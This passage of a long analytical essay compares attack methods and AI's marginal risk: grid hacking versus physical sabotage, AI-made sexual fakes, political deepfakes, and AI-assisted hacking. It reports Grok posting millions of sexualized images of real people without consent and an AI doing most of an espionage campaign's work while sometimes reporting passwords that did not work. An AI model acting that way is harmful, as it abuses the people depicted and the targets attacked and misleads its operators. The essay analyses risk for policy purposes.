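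Storms do more damage than animals. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), a yearly review by the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grids, reports record transmission outages from Hurricane Helene. Attackers with guns have also caused outages, as in December 2022, when gunfire at substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, some for around four days.

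Missiles do even more damage. In November 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that more than 10 million Ukrainians had no electricity after Russian strikes. Iran's national electricity company announced power cuts of up to two hours a day because of war damage to gas facilities, according to Walla's *החושך יורד על איראן* (2026).

The skeptics conclude that anyone who wants to turn off the lights has easier ways than hacking.

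### Why hacking a grid is slow

Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, gives the strongest version of this conclusion in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a trade-off among speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces an effect once it starts. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control means control over both the hacked system and what happens next. Because hackers have to stay hidden and work through equipment that belongs to somebody else, improving one of the three tends to worsen the other two.

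He tested this on five operations against Ukraine that he attributes to groups sponsored by Russia. Sandworm, a group that works for Russian military intelligence, carried out the two that hit the power grid. The first took 19 months to prepare. In December 2015 it cut power to 230,000 people for six hours, until employees switched to manual control. Less than 1% of the population lost power, and the lost electricity was about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption.

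The second attack, in December 2016, used more advanced software that could in theory have caused days of outages and lasting physical damage. The hackers made a mistake, and the company restored power in 75 minutes, in the middle of the night. Ukrainian media barely covered it. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation, including the 19 months before the first attack, so the second took only 12 more. The hackers evidently reused some of what they had learned.

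Physical sabotage in the same region caused a much larger outage with far less effort. A month before the first hack, saboteurs destroyed the power lines that connected Crimea to the Ukrainian mainland, and more than a million people lost power. The gap is even wider for missiles. The 2015 hack deprived Ukrainians of about 1.4 million person-hours of electricity (230,000 people for six hours). A missile strike that cuts power to ten million people exceeds that total within ten minutes.

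Maschmeyer's one exception, NotPetya, was not an attack on the grid. Sandworm released this data-destroying software in 2017 after only six months of preparation. It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and cost the country about 0.5% of its economic output, but it also spread to 65 countries, including Russia. Maschmeyer reads this as support for the trilemma, because Sandworm got speed and scale by losing control. That seems right, but it also means the trilemma does less to restrain attackers who don't mind whom they hit.

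Five operations in one conflict are a small sample, although Maschmeyer chose the conflict because he thought the trilemma was least likely to apply there. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Healey objected that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that hacking becomes less attractive as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

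He wrote in 2021 that Sandworm had given up disruptive attacks on Ukraine and gone back to spying. But Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, later reported that Sandworm had cut power in part of Ukraine in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes. A government that was already firing missiles evidently still saw some use in hacking.

### The record up to 2026

Several recent incidents fit Maschmeyer's account well. On December 29, 2025, during cold and snowy weather, hackers attacked wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The wind and solar farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, the attackers had spent a long time inside the network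 and stolen sensitive information, but security software blocked the destructive program when they tried to run it.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that the attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They did shut down equipment there, but the operators responded quickly and customers kept their heat.

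In July 2026, hackers shut down a small British power plant for four days (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, based on a report in the Telegraph). The attack did not affect the national supply. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (2026) quotes a British government source who called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

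Physical sabotage doesn't always cut anyone's power either. On September 1, 2026, a suspected saboteur in Germany forced five power plant units offline. The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026) puts their combined capacity at 4.2 gigawatts, about 20 times the supply that Ukraine lost in the 2016 hack. Consumers noticed nothing. In 2013, unknown people shot at a substation in California and did millions of dollars of damage, but the utility avoided a major outage by rerouting power.

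| Incident | Effect on customers | Duration | Arrests or charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, gunfire, 2013 | No major outage | n/a | No arrest announced in the following decade |
| Ukraine, hack, 2015 | 230,000 people lost power | 6 hours | US charges against Russian officers |
| Ukraine, hack, 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power | 75 minutes | US charges against Russian officers |
| Moore County, gunfire, 2022 | About 45,000 customers lost power | Up to about 4 days | No arrest announced in the first two years |
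| Poland, hack, 2025 | Customers kept heat and power | Brief outage at one plant | Investigators blame Russian groups |
| Britain, hack, 2026 | No effect on national supply | Plant offline for 4 days | Reports blame Iran-linked hackers |
| Germany, sabotage, 2026 | No effect on consumers | n/a | Suspect arrested within about a week |

The table supports the skeptics on damage. If everyone in Moore County had been without power for four full days, the gunfire would have caused about 4.3 million customer-hours of outages. Even a third of that would match the outages from the 2015 hack, which took one of the world's most capable hacking groups 19 months.

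But damage is only part of the comparison, and some of the skeptics' examples, squirrels and hurricanes, don't belong in it because they aren't attackers. The outages they cause are a good reason to pay for repair crews and spare parts, but they don't show which method an attacker would choose. Unlike a storm, an attacker can also wait for the worst moment, and the attackers in Poland struck in freezing weather just before the New Year.

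Missiles are a real alternative to hacking only for a government that is willing to go to war. Russia can bombard Ukraine's grid because it is already fighting Ukraine. A missile fired at a Polish power plant would be an attack on NATO, and nobody has treated the December 2025 hack as one. Maschmeyer himself says hacking is appealing because it promises a cheaper and less risky alternative to force.

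### Punishment as a cost

Someone who shoots at a substation has to be near it, and could leave evidence or run into the police. A hacker can work from another continent, perhaps protected by a government that won't extradite them. The five factors of attack potential don't include what happens to the attacker afterward.

The rational-choice model does include it, as the chance of punishment times the penalty. For comparing physical and remote attacks, it helps to split that chance in two:

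expected punishment = *d* · *r* · *F*,

where *d* is the chance that the authorities identify the attacker, *r* is the chance that they can reach an attacker they have identified, and *F* is the penalty.

The numbers below are invented. All three attackers want the same outage, and the remote method takes five times the resources of the physical one.

| | Physical attack | Remote attack from a state that refuses extradition | Remote attack from inside the victim's country |
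|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of identification, *d* | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of reaching the attacker, *r* | 90% | 2% | 90% |
| Penalty, *F* | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Expected punishment | 54 | 2.4 | 108 |
| Total cost | 64 | 52.4 | 158 |

The physical attack takes far fewer resources, but once punishment is taken into account, the better choice depends on where the attacker lives. For someone abroad, it is the remote attack, even though investigators are twice as likely to work out who did it. Hacking is the worst choice of all for someone who lives in the victim's country.

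The result also depends on how often police identify physical attackers. If they would identify fewer than about 24%, the physical attack is again the easier option, even for the person abroad. A rate that low is a realistic possibility, since investigators announced no arrests for years after either of the American shootings. In Germany, by contrast, police arrested a suspect within about a week, according to ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). Three cases can't establish a rate, but they show that being at the scene makes arrest possible rather than certain.

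Hackers are often less anonymous than people assume. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers by name over destructive hacking, including the attacks on Ukraine's grid. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, so for these officers *d* was close to 1 and *r* was close to zero.

It was less clear who carried out the Polish attack. CERT Polska linked it to a group that The Hacker News (2026) connects to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had named a different group with moderate confidence. Both attributions pointed to Russia, which may be enough for a government deciding on sanctions, but a prosecutor has to identify the individuals responsible.

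Sanctions can hurt a government that sponsors hackers even if no individual goes to prison. The United States imposed them on Russia after NotPetya, and Maschmeyer counts them as a significant harm that Russia had not foreseen. For a government, *F* is therefore the harm from sanctions or retaliation, and *r* is rarely as low as 2%.

Attackers can also stay out of reach, and so lower their expected punishment, without hacking. A government can pay a local person to commit sabotage, and the local person is the one who goes to prison. It can also use a drone. A month before the German grid attacks, Germany's government blamed Russia for trying to attack an airport with a drone full of explosives.

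### Attackers who want to be known

Some attackers want people to know what they did. Police in Germany found several letters claiming responsibility for the grid sabotage and describing it as part of the fight against fossil fuels. Officials at first could not rule out a foreign power. Blaming one would have defeated an activist's purpose, since nobody would have connected the damage with coal.

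For such a person, traceability is partly a benefit. Suppose an activist values public credit for the cause at 100 units, the physical attack is certain to bring it, and people would mistake the remote attack for an equipment failure four times out of five. The physical attack then brings 80 units more credit on average. This outweighs the 11.6-unit advantage the remote attack would have if the activist could somehow carry it out from abroad at the cost in the table.

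To the people affected, a brief outage caused by a hacker could look much the same as one caused by an ordinary fault. In November 2026, for example, a short circuit cut power to parts of Israel for about 20 minutes, according to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026).

An anonymous letter can win credit for a cause without identifying the person who sent it, although each letter also gives the police evidence. Similarly, governments sometimes seem to want the victim to know who was responsible without being able to prove it. The Telegraph's report on the British plant suggests that the hackers may have meant to demonstrate what Iran could do, which would explain why they targeted a plant too small to matter.

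Maschmeyer is skeptical of such explanations. Commentators have read the attacks on Ukraine's grid as a signal to NATO and as a reminder to Ukraine of its weakness, and he argues that a signal open to so many readings is a poor one. His argument is reasonable, but the sender may still have intended a confusing signal. It is safest for analysts not to assume whether an attacker wants to avoid being identified.

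### Access held in reserve

The trilemma measures speed from the start of a hacking operation, but a government can do most of the work in peacetime, years before it has any reason to attack. In February 2024, American agencies including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned that Volt Typhoon, which they described as a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had positioned itself inside the networks of American infrastructure operators, including energy companies. They believed that the group wanted to be able to disrupt that infrastructure in a crisis or war, and that it had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. China has denied involvement.

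This is a serious reply to Maschmeyer. If the 31 months of preparation are already complete, the delay that matters is the time between the order and the outage, which could be short. It also weakens any argument based on the record of past outages, because access that nobody has used doesn't appear in that record. The group that CERT Polska blamed for the attack in Poland had long been interested in energy companies, but nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack before.

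Access doesn't keep forever, though. Companies replace equipment and sometimes find the intruder. Suppose that hidden access to one network has a 95% chance of surviving each month. After two years, the chance that it still works is

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29.

An attacker with access to ten such networks would have about a 97% chance of still being in at least one if the discoveries were independent. But they often won't be, because a company that finds an intruder can warn the others what to look for. The February 2024 warning served this purpose.

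Hackers who keep their access may still fail when they try to use it, as happened at the large Polish heating plant. The 2015 attack in Ukraine could have failed even before that point, because all the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months beforehand. None of them reported it or acted on it, and Maschmeyer attributes the hackers' success mostly to luck. Access held in reserve is therefore a real but unreliable advantage of hacking, and a government would probably want a backup.

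### Remote off-switches

Remote access also allows one fault to affect many places at once. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of the University of Cambridge raised this problem in *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), as energy companies were starting to install smart meters in large numbers. Many of the meters had a switch that let the company disconnect a home remotely, mainly to move customers who hadn't paid their bills onto prepayment. They warned that anyone who gained control of the switches could cut power to a large part of a country without touching a power plant or a transmission line.

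As with radio tracking of cars, this attack has a high fixed cost and almost no cost per target, so comparing it with disconnecting one house by hand makes little sense. The better physical comparison is an attack on the equipment that supplies a whole region. The skeptics have a stronger case there, because such attacks have cut people's power.

Anderson and Fuloria suggested requiring more than one party to approve a disconnection, limiting how many the system can carry out in a given time, and letting people override the switch locally. A limit is particularly effective because it removes the attacker's advantage of scale. If a company's system can disconnect no more than 1,000 homes an hour, an attacker would need about six weeks to reach a million, and somebody would notice on the first day. The limit would not affect a company that disconnects a few hundred late payers a week.

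### Hijacked household devices

Academics have argued since 2018 over whether an attacker could disturb the grid through the appliances connected to it. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) considers an attack using internet-connected appliances that draw a lot of power, such as heaters and air conditioners, hijacked to form a botnet, a large group of devices controlled by one person. In its simulations, changing the appliances' demand all at once could cause local outages and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. In one simulation, a 1% rise in demand set off failures that affected 86% of a national grid's load.

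Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, reached a much less alarming result by changing the assumptions. The earlier simulations had left out a standard protection that automatically disconnects small, preselected groups of customers (but not places such as hospitals) when the grid is short of power, so that everything else keeps running. They had also left out the delay before an overloaded line shuts off. They modeled the first moments after an attack separately from its later effects, using different grids for each, and the grid for the first moments had at most nine connection points.

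Huang and colleagues included all of this in one simulation of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The earlier attacks caused no blackout when repeated there. The researchers then tried stronger attacks, some assuming an attacker who controlled millions of air conditioners. The worst of these split the grid into separate parts or led to controlled power cuts, but a blackout of the whole system was still very difficult to cause.

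This dispute, like the early one over stop-sign stickers, is about whether the attack works at all. Huang and colleagues have the better evidence, since they tested a far larger grid and included protections that real grids have. But their result depends on what the attacker knows. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) questioned their reassuring conclusion and found that an attacker with extra knowledge of the grid and its current state could mount more sophisticated attacks. Alvaro Cardenas worked on both papers. Soltan's group had already worked on defenses in *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018).

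The simulations also leave out most of the effort an attack would take. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker already fully controls part of the demand, and *BlackIoT* likewise assumes an existing botnet. A fair comparison with gunfire or explosives would include the effort of hijacking the appliances, which could be small if a popular brand has the same flaw in every unit and very large if the attacker needs a different method for each manufacturer. It would also include the effort of learning enough about the grid to get past its protections. By Maschmeyer's count, Sandworm needed 14 months after reaching the control systems to learn how to turn off the power.

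## Marginal risk: AI-made fakes when editing software already existed

Comparing a hijacked heater with a rifle shows which attack is easier, but not how much harm the heater attack would add. A company or government deciding whether to restrict a technology needs to estimate that added harm, which is called the technology's marginal risk. Using this concept, people can try to measure how much it matters that attackers already have easier ways. The marginal risk can be close to zero or very large.

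Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess it. Their subject was general-purpose AI models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, anyone can download. A developer who releases the weights can't take them back or see what people do with them. The method has six steps:

1. Name the misuse, how it would work, and who would do it with what resources.
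2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defenses work against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 describe the baseline, the existing situation to which the analyst compares any change. The usual easier-attacks argument skips steps 3 and 5, which can raise or lower the estimate of added risk. A phishing email written by AI still has to get past the filters that stop emails written by people, so making the emails easier to write may add little risk. But police who can cope with today's volume of child abuse images might not cope if AI generated many more.

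Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Four of the six, on targeted phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence of marginal risk. This lack of evidence doesn't make the four studies wrong, as the paper stresses, or make open models safe. The one complete study, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, had a baseline (less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated) and identified new harms, such as moderators having to search through lifelike fakes to find real children.

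The paper then made a preliminary assessment of two misuses. It rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because attackers had used automated tools for years. But it rated the marginal risk of sexual images made without consent as considerable, and doubted that defenders could do much about it.

The first rating is harder to defend now that models such as Mythos find software flaws. It depended on an assumption Kapoor and colleagues had listed, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

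The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline. It adds that a comparison made on release day isn't conclusive, because users can later modify an open model and weaken its protections.

Marginal risk is hard to assess partly because showing that a system can do harm is much easier than comparing it with the alternatives. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates whether a system can do something harmful, how well it does it compared with other methods, and whether anyone uses it that way. Evidence of actual use is scarce for most misuses of AI, but there is now a good deal of it for sexual images.

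### "Photoshop already exists"

People were making fake sexual images long before generative AI. Kapoor and colleagues cite Photoshop fakes from the 2000s and a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women by 2020, using older face-swapping methods. But each convincing Photoshop fake takes skill and work. Once somebody has adapted an open model to make these images, people with no skill can use it.

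By the end of 2025, some people making fakes didn't need to find a special tool. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older process as four steps: getting a tool, getting a photograph of the victim, generating the fake in private, and posting it somewhere. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, reduced these to one. A user replied to somebody's photo with a request, and Grok posted the altered picture publicly in the same thread.

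The images Grok posted next are the closest thing to a test of the Photoshop argument. From December 31, 2025 to January 8, 2026, it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualized images, but it also counted images of men and children, and of people in swimwear. At the lower estimate, Grok took about half a day to match the Telegram bot's 100,000. The comparison is loose, since many of Grok's images showed bikinis rather than nudity, and neither estimate could establish who had consented.

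Photoshop was available throughout, as were dedicated "nudifying" apps. If they had already been meeting the demand, Grok should have made little difference.

But ease can't be the whole explanation, because Grok could already edit images before December 31. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to that day, when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. This looks like the imitation researchers have studied in hijackers, except that X's users could copy what they saw in seconds, while a would-be hijacker who sees a successful hijacking on the news still has to carry one out.

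X restricted the feature to paying users on January 8 and later said it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing. In the sample collected for AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026), the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% by mid-January. Nobody knows how far total abuse fell, because Grok's separate app and website still produced sexual content in private, and some users may have moved there.

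Kapoor and colleagues had noted that the developer of a closed model can enforce limits on such images, while users of an open model can easily get around them. But the owner of Grok on X could change its rules overnight, and did so only after it had generated millions of them. An open model adds much less risk when the alternative is a closed model with weak limits.

Some abuse continued on X. Fontana and colleagues sampled public conversations from February 19 to March 27 and could analyze about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of them (3.05%), a user asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and received one. The share falls to 2.94% without users who said the picture was of themselves, although a user's wording doesn't prove whether anyone consented. At that rate, a million such conversations would produce about 29,000 images of other people.

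In their figures, the 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 80% of whom appeared only once in the sample. The other 170 accounted for 56% of the cases. This small, committed group might well have learned to use another tool, but many of the one-time users, like joyriders faced with an immobilizer, would probably not have bothered with a harder method.

### Fakes made by schoolchildren

Schoolchildren are the clearest case of people who could not easily have made such fakes before. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used an app to turn social media photos of more than 30 girls at the school into fake nude images. The case appears in Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of the teenagers surveyed, 8% had made AI-generated sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls), and 18% had made it or knew someone who had.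 Not all of this is abuse, because the question also covered pictures of fictional characters and of the teenagers themselves, but nearly two thirds of that 18% said the content showed themselves or people they knew. One 17-year-old boy said the appeal was that there were "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over".

Surveys differ widely on how common it is. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, surveyed 557 Americans of the same ages, and 55% said they had made at least one image with nudifying software. That is about seven times Common Sense Media's figure, though both include consensual use. The estimates for victims are even further apart. In Steel's survey, 36% said somebody had made such an image of them without consent. Education Week (2026) reports a survey by the child-safety group Thorn in which 4% of teenagers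 said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them.

The lower figures seem more believable, mainly because they roughly agree with one another. UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said somebody had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was as many as one child in 25, or about one in a typical classroom. Teachers' reports are harder to interpret because several teachers at one school may be describing the same incident. According to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*, almost one in four secondary teachers said a pupil at their school had made a sexual image of a classmate.

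None of these surveys measured how many teenagers were making such pictures with Photoshop ten years ago, so nobody can calculate the change. The share was surely much lower than 8%, but that is a judgment about how many 14-year-olds had the skill and patience.

Existing defenses did little to make up for the change. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of X, published in 2024, in which the platform removed no images within three weeks when they were reported as nonconsensual sexual content, but removed images quickly after copyright complaints. They also cite a study of three forums where people make these fakes, which found that a new US regulation had not reduced the activity. The Photoshop argument still works for malicious people who are already skilled editors, since they gain little from AI, but it fails for nearly everyone else.

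### "Cheap fakes are enough"

Skeptics make a similar argument about politics. Anyone who wants to mislead voters can make a "cheap fake" without AI, by putting a false caption on a real photograph or slowing down a video so that a politician seems drunk, as people did with a video of Nancy Pelosi in 2019.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier gave the fullest version of this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They responded to common fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. They argued that more misinformation would matter little because most people see very little of it and those who look for it already find plenty. They also argued that propagandists could already make convincing fakes but mostly settled for crude ones, and that tailoring a message to its reader persuades people less than many assume.

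Kapoor and colleagues made a related criticism of a 2023 study of AI and propaganda. The study showed that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, which includes running accounts and avoiding moderators. Kapoor and colleagues thought distribution probably costs far more than writing.

Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supported the skeptics. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the framework, examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Journalists had identified all the cases, so the sample excludes fakes that went undetected. Tools for making video have also improved a great deal since then.

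By 2026 American campaigns were using AI routinely. Nieman Lab (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, reports that spending on such ads in the midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The ratio is so large partly because the 2024 total was small; it must have been under about $63,000. The $187 million was spent on promotion, and campaigns would have bought much of that airtime anyway for conventional ads. Some of the AI footage only replaced stock footage, according to Fortune (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, but one ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. Researchers had found 220 AI-made videos by October 11, and more than 70% of them did not disclose the AI.

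So anyone who expected political deepfakes to stay rare was wrong. Spending figures can't show whether they changed many votes. But the midterms do expose a gap in the skeptics' argument. That argument fits a foreign propagandist with no audience better than a Senate campaign, which already has the money, airtime and supporters to distribute a fake.

The two predictions fared differently largely because making the picture is a bigger share of the work in a sexual fake than in a propaganda operation. Suppose it takes 90 of the 100 units of effort for a sexual fake but only 10 of the 100 for a propaganda operation, and AI cuts this part by nine tenths. The sexual fake now takes 19 units of effort, and the propaganda operation takes 91.

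Fake nudes can also do harm without reaching many people or deceiving anyone. One can humiliate a girl in front of thirty classmates who all know it is fake, whereas a political fake has to reach many voters and change what some of them believe or do.

### Putting numbers on marginal risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed a general way to make such estimates and tried it out on hacking. They multiply four quantities:

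*R* = *N* · *a* · *s* · *D*,

where *N* is the number of attackers, *a* the attempts each makes in a year, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage from a success. When an attack has several steps that must all work, *s* is the product of their individual chances. The analyst estimates everything first for a world without AI and then for a world with it. The marginal risk is

Δ*R* = *R*(with AI) − *R*(without AI).

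The baseline comes from past incidents and expert judgment. For the second estimate, the researchers take tasks from a standard test of AI ability. They ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess and a plausible range, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then draws many random values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible harms instead of one number. To check that reviewers weren't simply approving everything, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

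It is important to distinguish the number of attackers from their success rate. In a hypothetical case, each successful attack does one unit of damage, and AI barely improves anyone's chance of success but makes each attempt much less work. Many more unskilled people therefore try, so total damage can rise.

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, without AI | 100 | 10 | 50% | 500 |
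| Unskilled, without AI | 200 | 2 | 20% | 80 |
| Skilled, with AI | 100 | 10 | 52% | 520 |
| Unskilled, with AI | 5,000 | 2 | 22% | 2,200 |

Total harm rises from 580 to 2,720 units, so the marginal risk is 2,140 units, and all but 20 of those come from the unskilled group. An experiment that gave volunteers a task with and without AI would show an improvement of two percentage points. Applying that improvement to the original 300 attackers would give an estimate of 608 units, an increase of about 5%, when the true increase is about 370%. In the Grok episode, as in the table, most of the added harm probably came from unskilled users, but nobody has the figures to make the same calculation.

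Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although a method that works better should attract more people. Their scenarios also lean toward familiar kinds of attack, and they expect to underestimate harms in which a few rare disasters cause most of the damage. The results are also hard to check against reality because AI models and attackers' behavior are both changing.

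Subtraction also magnifies uncertainty about the baseline. Suppose an analyst knows that 900 attacks succeeded this year and estimates that 400 to 800 would have succeeded without AI. The marginal figure is then between 100 and 500. For sexual images, even this year's total is uncertain by a factor of several.

A marginal risk that is small as a percentage can still be large in absolute terms. If fraud already costs a country $10 billion a year and AI raises that by 2%, the extra loss is $200 million. If AI triples a rare crime that used to cost $1 million a year, the extra loss is $2 million, a hundredth as much.

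## New attackers and automation: what AI adds for hackers

Criminals were breaking into computers on an enormous scale before AI could help them, and most of their methods were simple. In a 2025 report, the telecommunications company Verizon reviewed more than 12,000 data breaches. The two most common ways in were stolen logins, used in 22% of breaches, and software flaws, used in 20%. Thieves sell stolen passwords in bulk, and criminal groups rent out ready-made ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

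Ordinary phishing also works well enough. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent fake phishing emails to 7,225 university students. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration. Hackers can think of such a threat without AI, so skeptics conclude that AI adds little to what hackers already have.

### The Binance theft

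The skeptics' best recent example is the October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, one of the largest thefts in history. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* summarizes the company's account of a campaign that began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, then took the money through a third engineer's computer.

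Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the hackers' only new step was using one of Binance's own AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. He described every other step as classic and said that "none of it required a model."

Others blame AI more generally. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Roberts (2026, *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*) expects AI to make such attacks much worse. But Zhao's daily count has no baseline, so it can't show what AI contributed.

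In early November, nobody had confirmed whether the Binance hackers used AI of their own. The South Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, thought it likely because the exchange was so well protected. This is a weak reason, since hackers got into well-protected companies long before AI. Segal's statement doesn't settle whether they used it either, because AI can speed up a step that doesn't require it.

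The theft is good evidence for the skeptics' view of one kind of attacker. A group with government backing, months to prepare and billions to gain can hire or train the experts it needs. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) also expected the AI of their time to help such groups only a little.

The theft is much weaker evidence about attackers with less skill, less time or poorer victims. AI could enable attacks by people who could not carry them out before, let skilled attackers take on more victims, and make it worthwhile to attack victims who were previously too small to be worth the effort.

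### People who could not attack before

In October 2024, a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used AI chatbots to write ransomware. He received a suspended sentence, and the police knew of no damage. A few months later, Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of breaking into a mobile phone company's system with some help from ChatGPT. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a ransomware seller who seemed unable to build it without AI and charged $400 to $1,200 for a package.

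These cases show that it happens, but not how often, because police and AI companies can count only the people they catch. Unskilled hackers have always been able to use other people's tools. Anyone who bought that ransomware, for instance, didn't need AI. AI gives beginners a new ability only when nobody sells a tool for what they want to do.

Anthropic reported that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked Mythos to find a serious software flaw overnight. By morning they had a complete working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. But they were still engineers, and they worked for the company that built the model, so their success is a poor guide to what a teenager could do with it.

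*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison. It studied a beginner who used AI in hacking exercises and found that this made it easier to get started. But exercises have a known solution, and failing one carries no legal risk.

Models have improved very quickly at such exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute, in a summary quoted by OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, said that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The Decoder reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. It still could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. A beginner with such a model would therefore mainly threaten the great many people with poor security.

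### More victims for each skilled attacker

Anthropic's August 2025 report also describes a criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them, sometimes for more than $500,000. In November 2025, the company reported an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions. The hackers got into only a few targets, partly because the AI sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

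The pace has since increased. Google reported in September 2026 that an intruder had used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of login details in less than six hours.

None of these incidents has a comparison group, so they can't show how many victims the same attackers would have reached without AI. For phishing, researchers can run a controlled trial. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email and 54% for an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI tool looked each person up online and wrote an individual email. The click rate was 54% when the tool worked alone and 56% when a person checked its work.

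With about 25 people in each group, one more click would raise a group's click rate by four percentage points, so the trial can't show whether the experts or the AI wrote better emails. Both clearly did better than the ordinary scam. The participants may have been unusually trusting, since they had signed up for what they thought was targeted marketing and had told the researchers where and what they studied.

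The difference in effort was much larger than any difference in clicks. Researching one person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI tool did it for about four cents.

Heiding and colleagues used these results to estimate profits. They assumed that each successful theft brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a rate they borrowed from legitimate marketing because nobody has a good figure for crime. Then

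expected income per email = click rate × 2.35% × $136.

The table applies their assumptions to a criminal who could otherwise earn $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage in 2023. The cost includes one cent to send each email.

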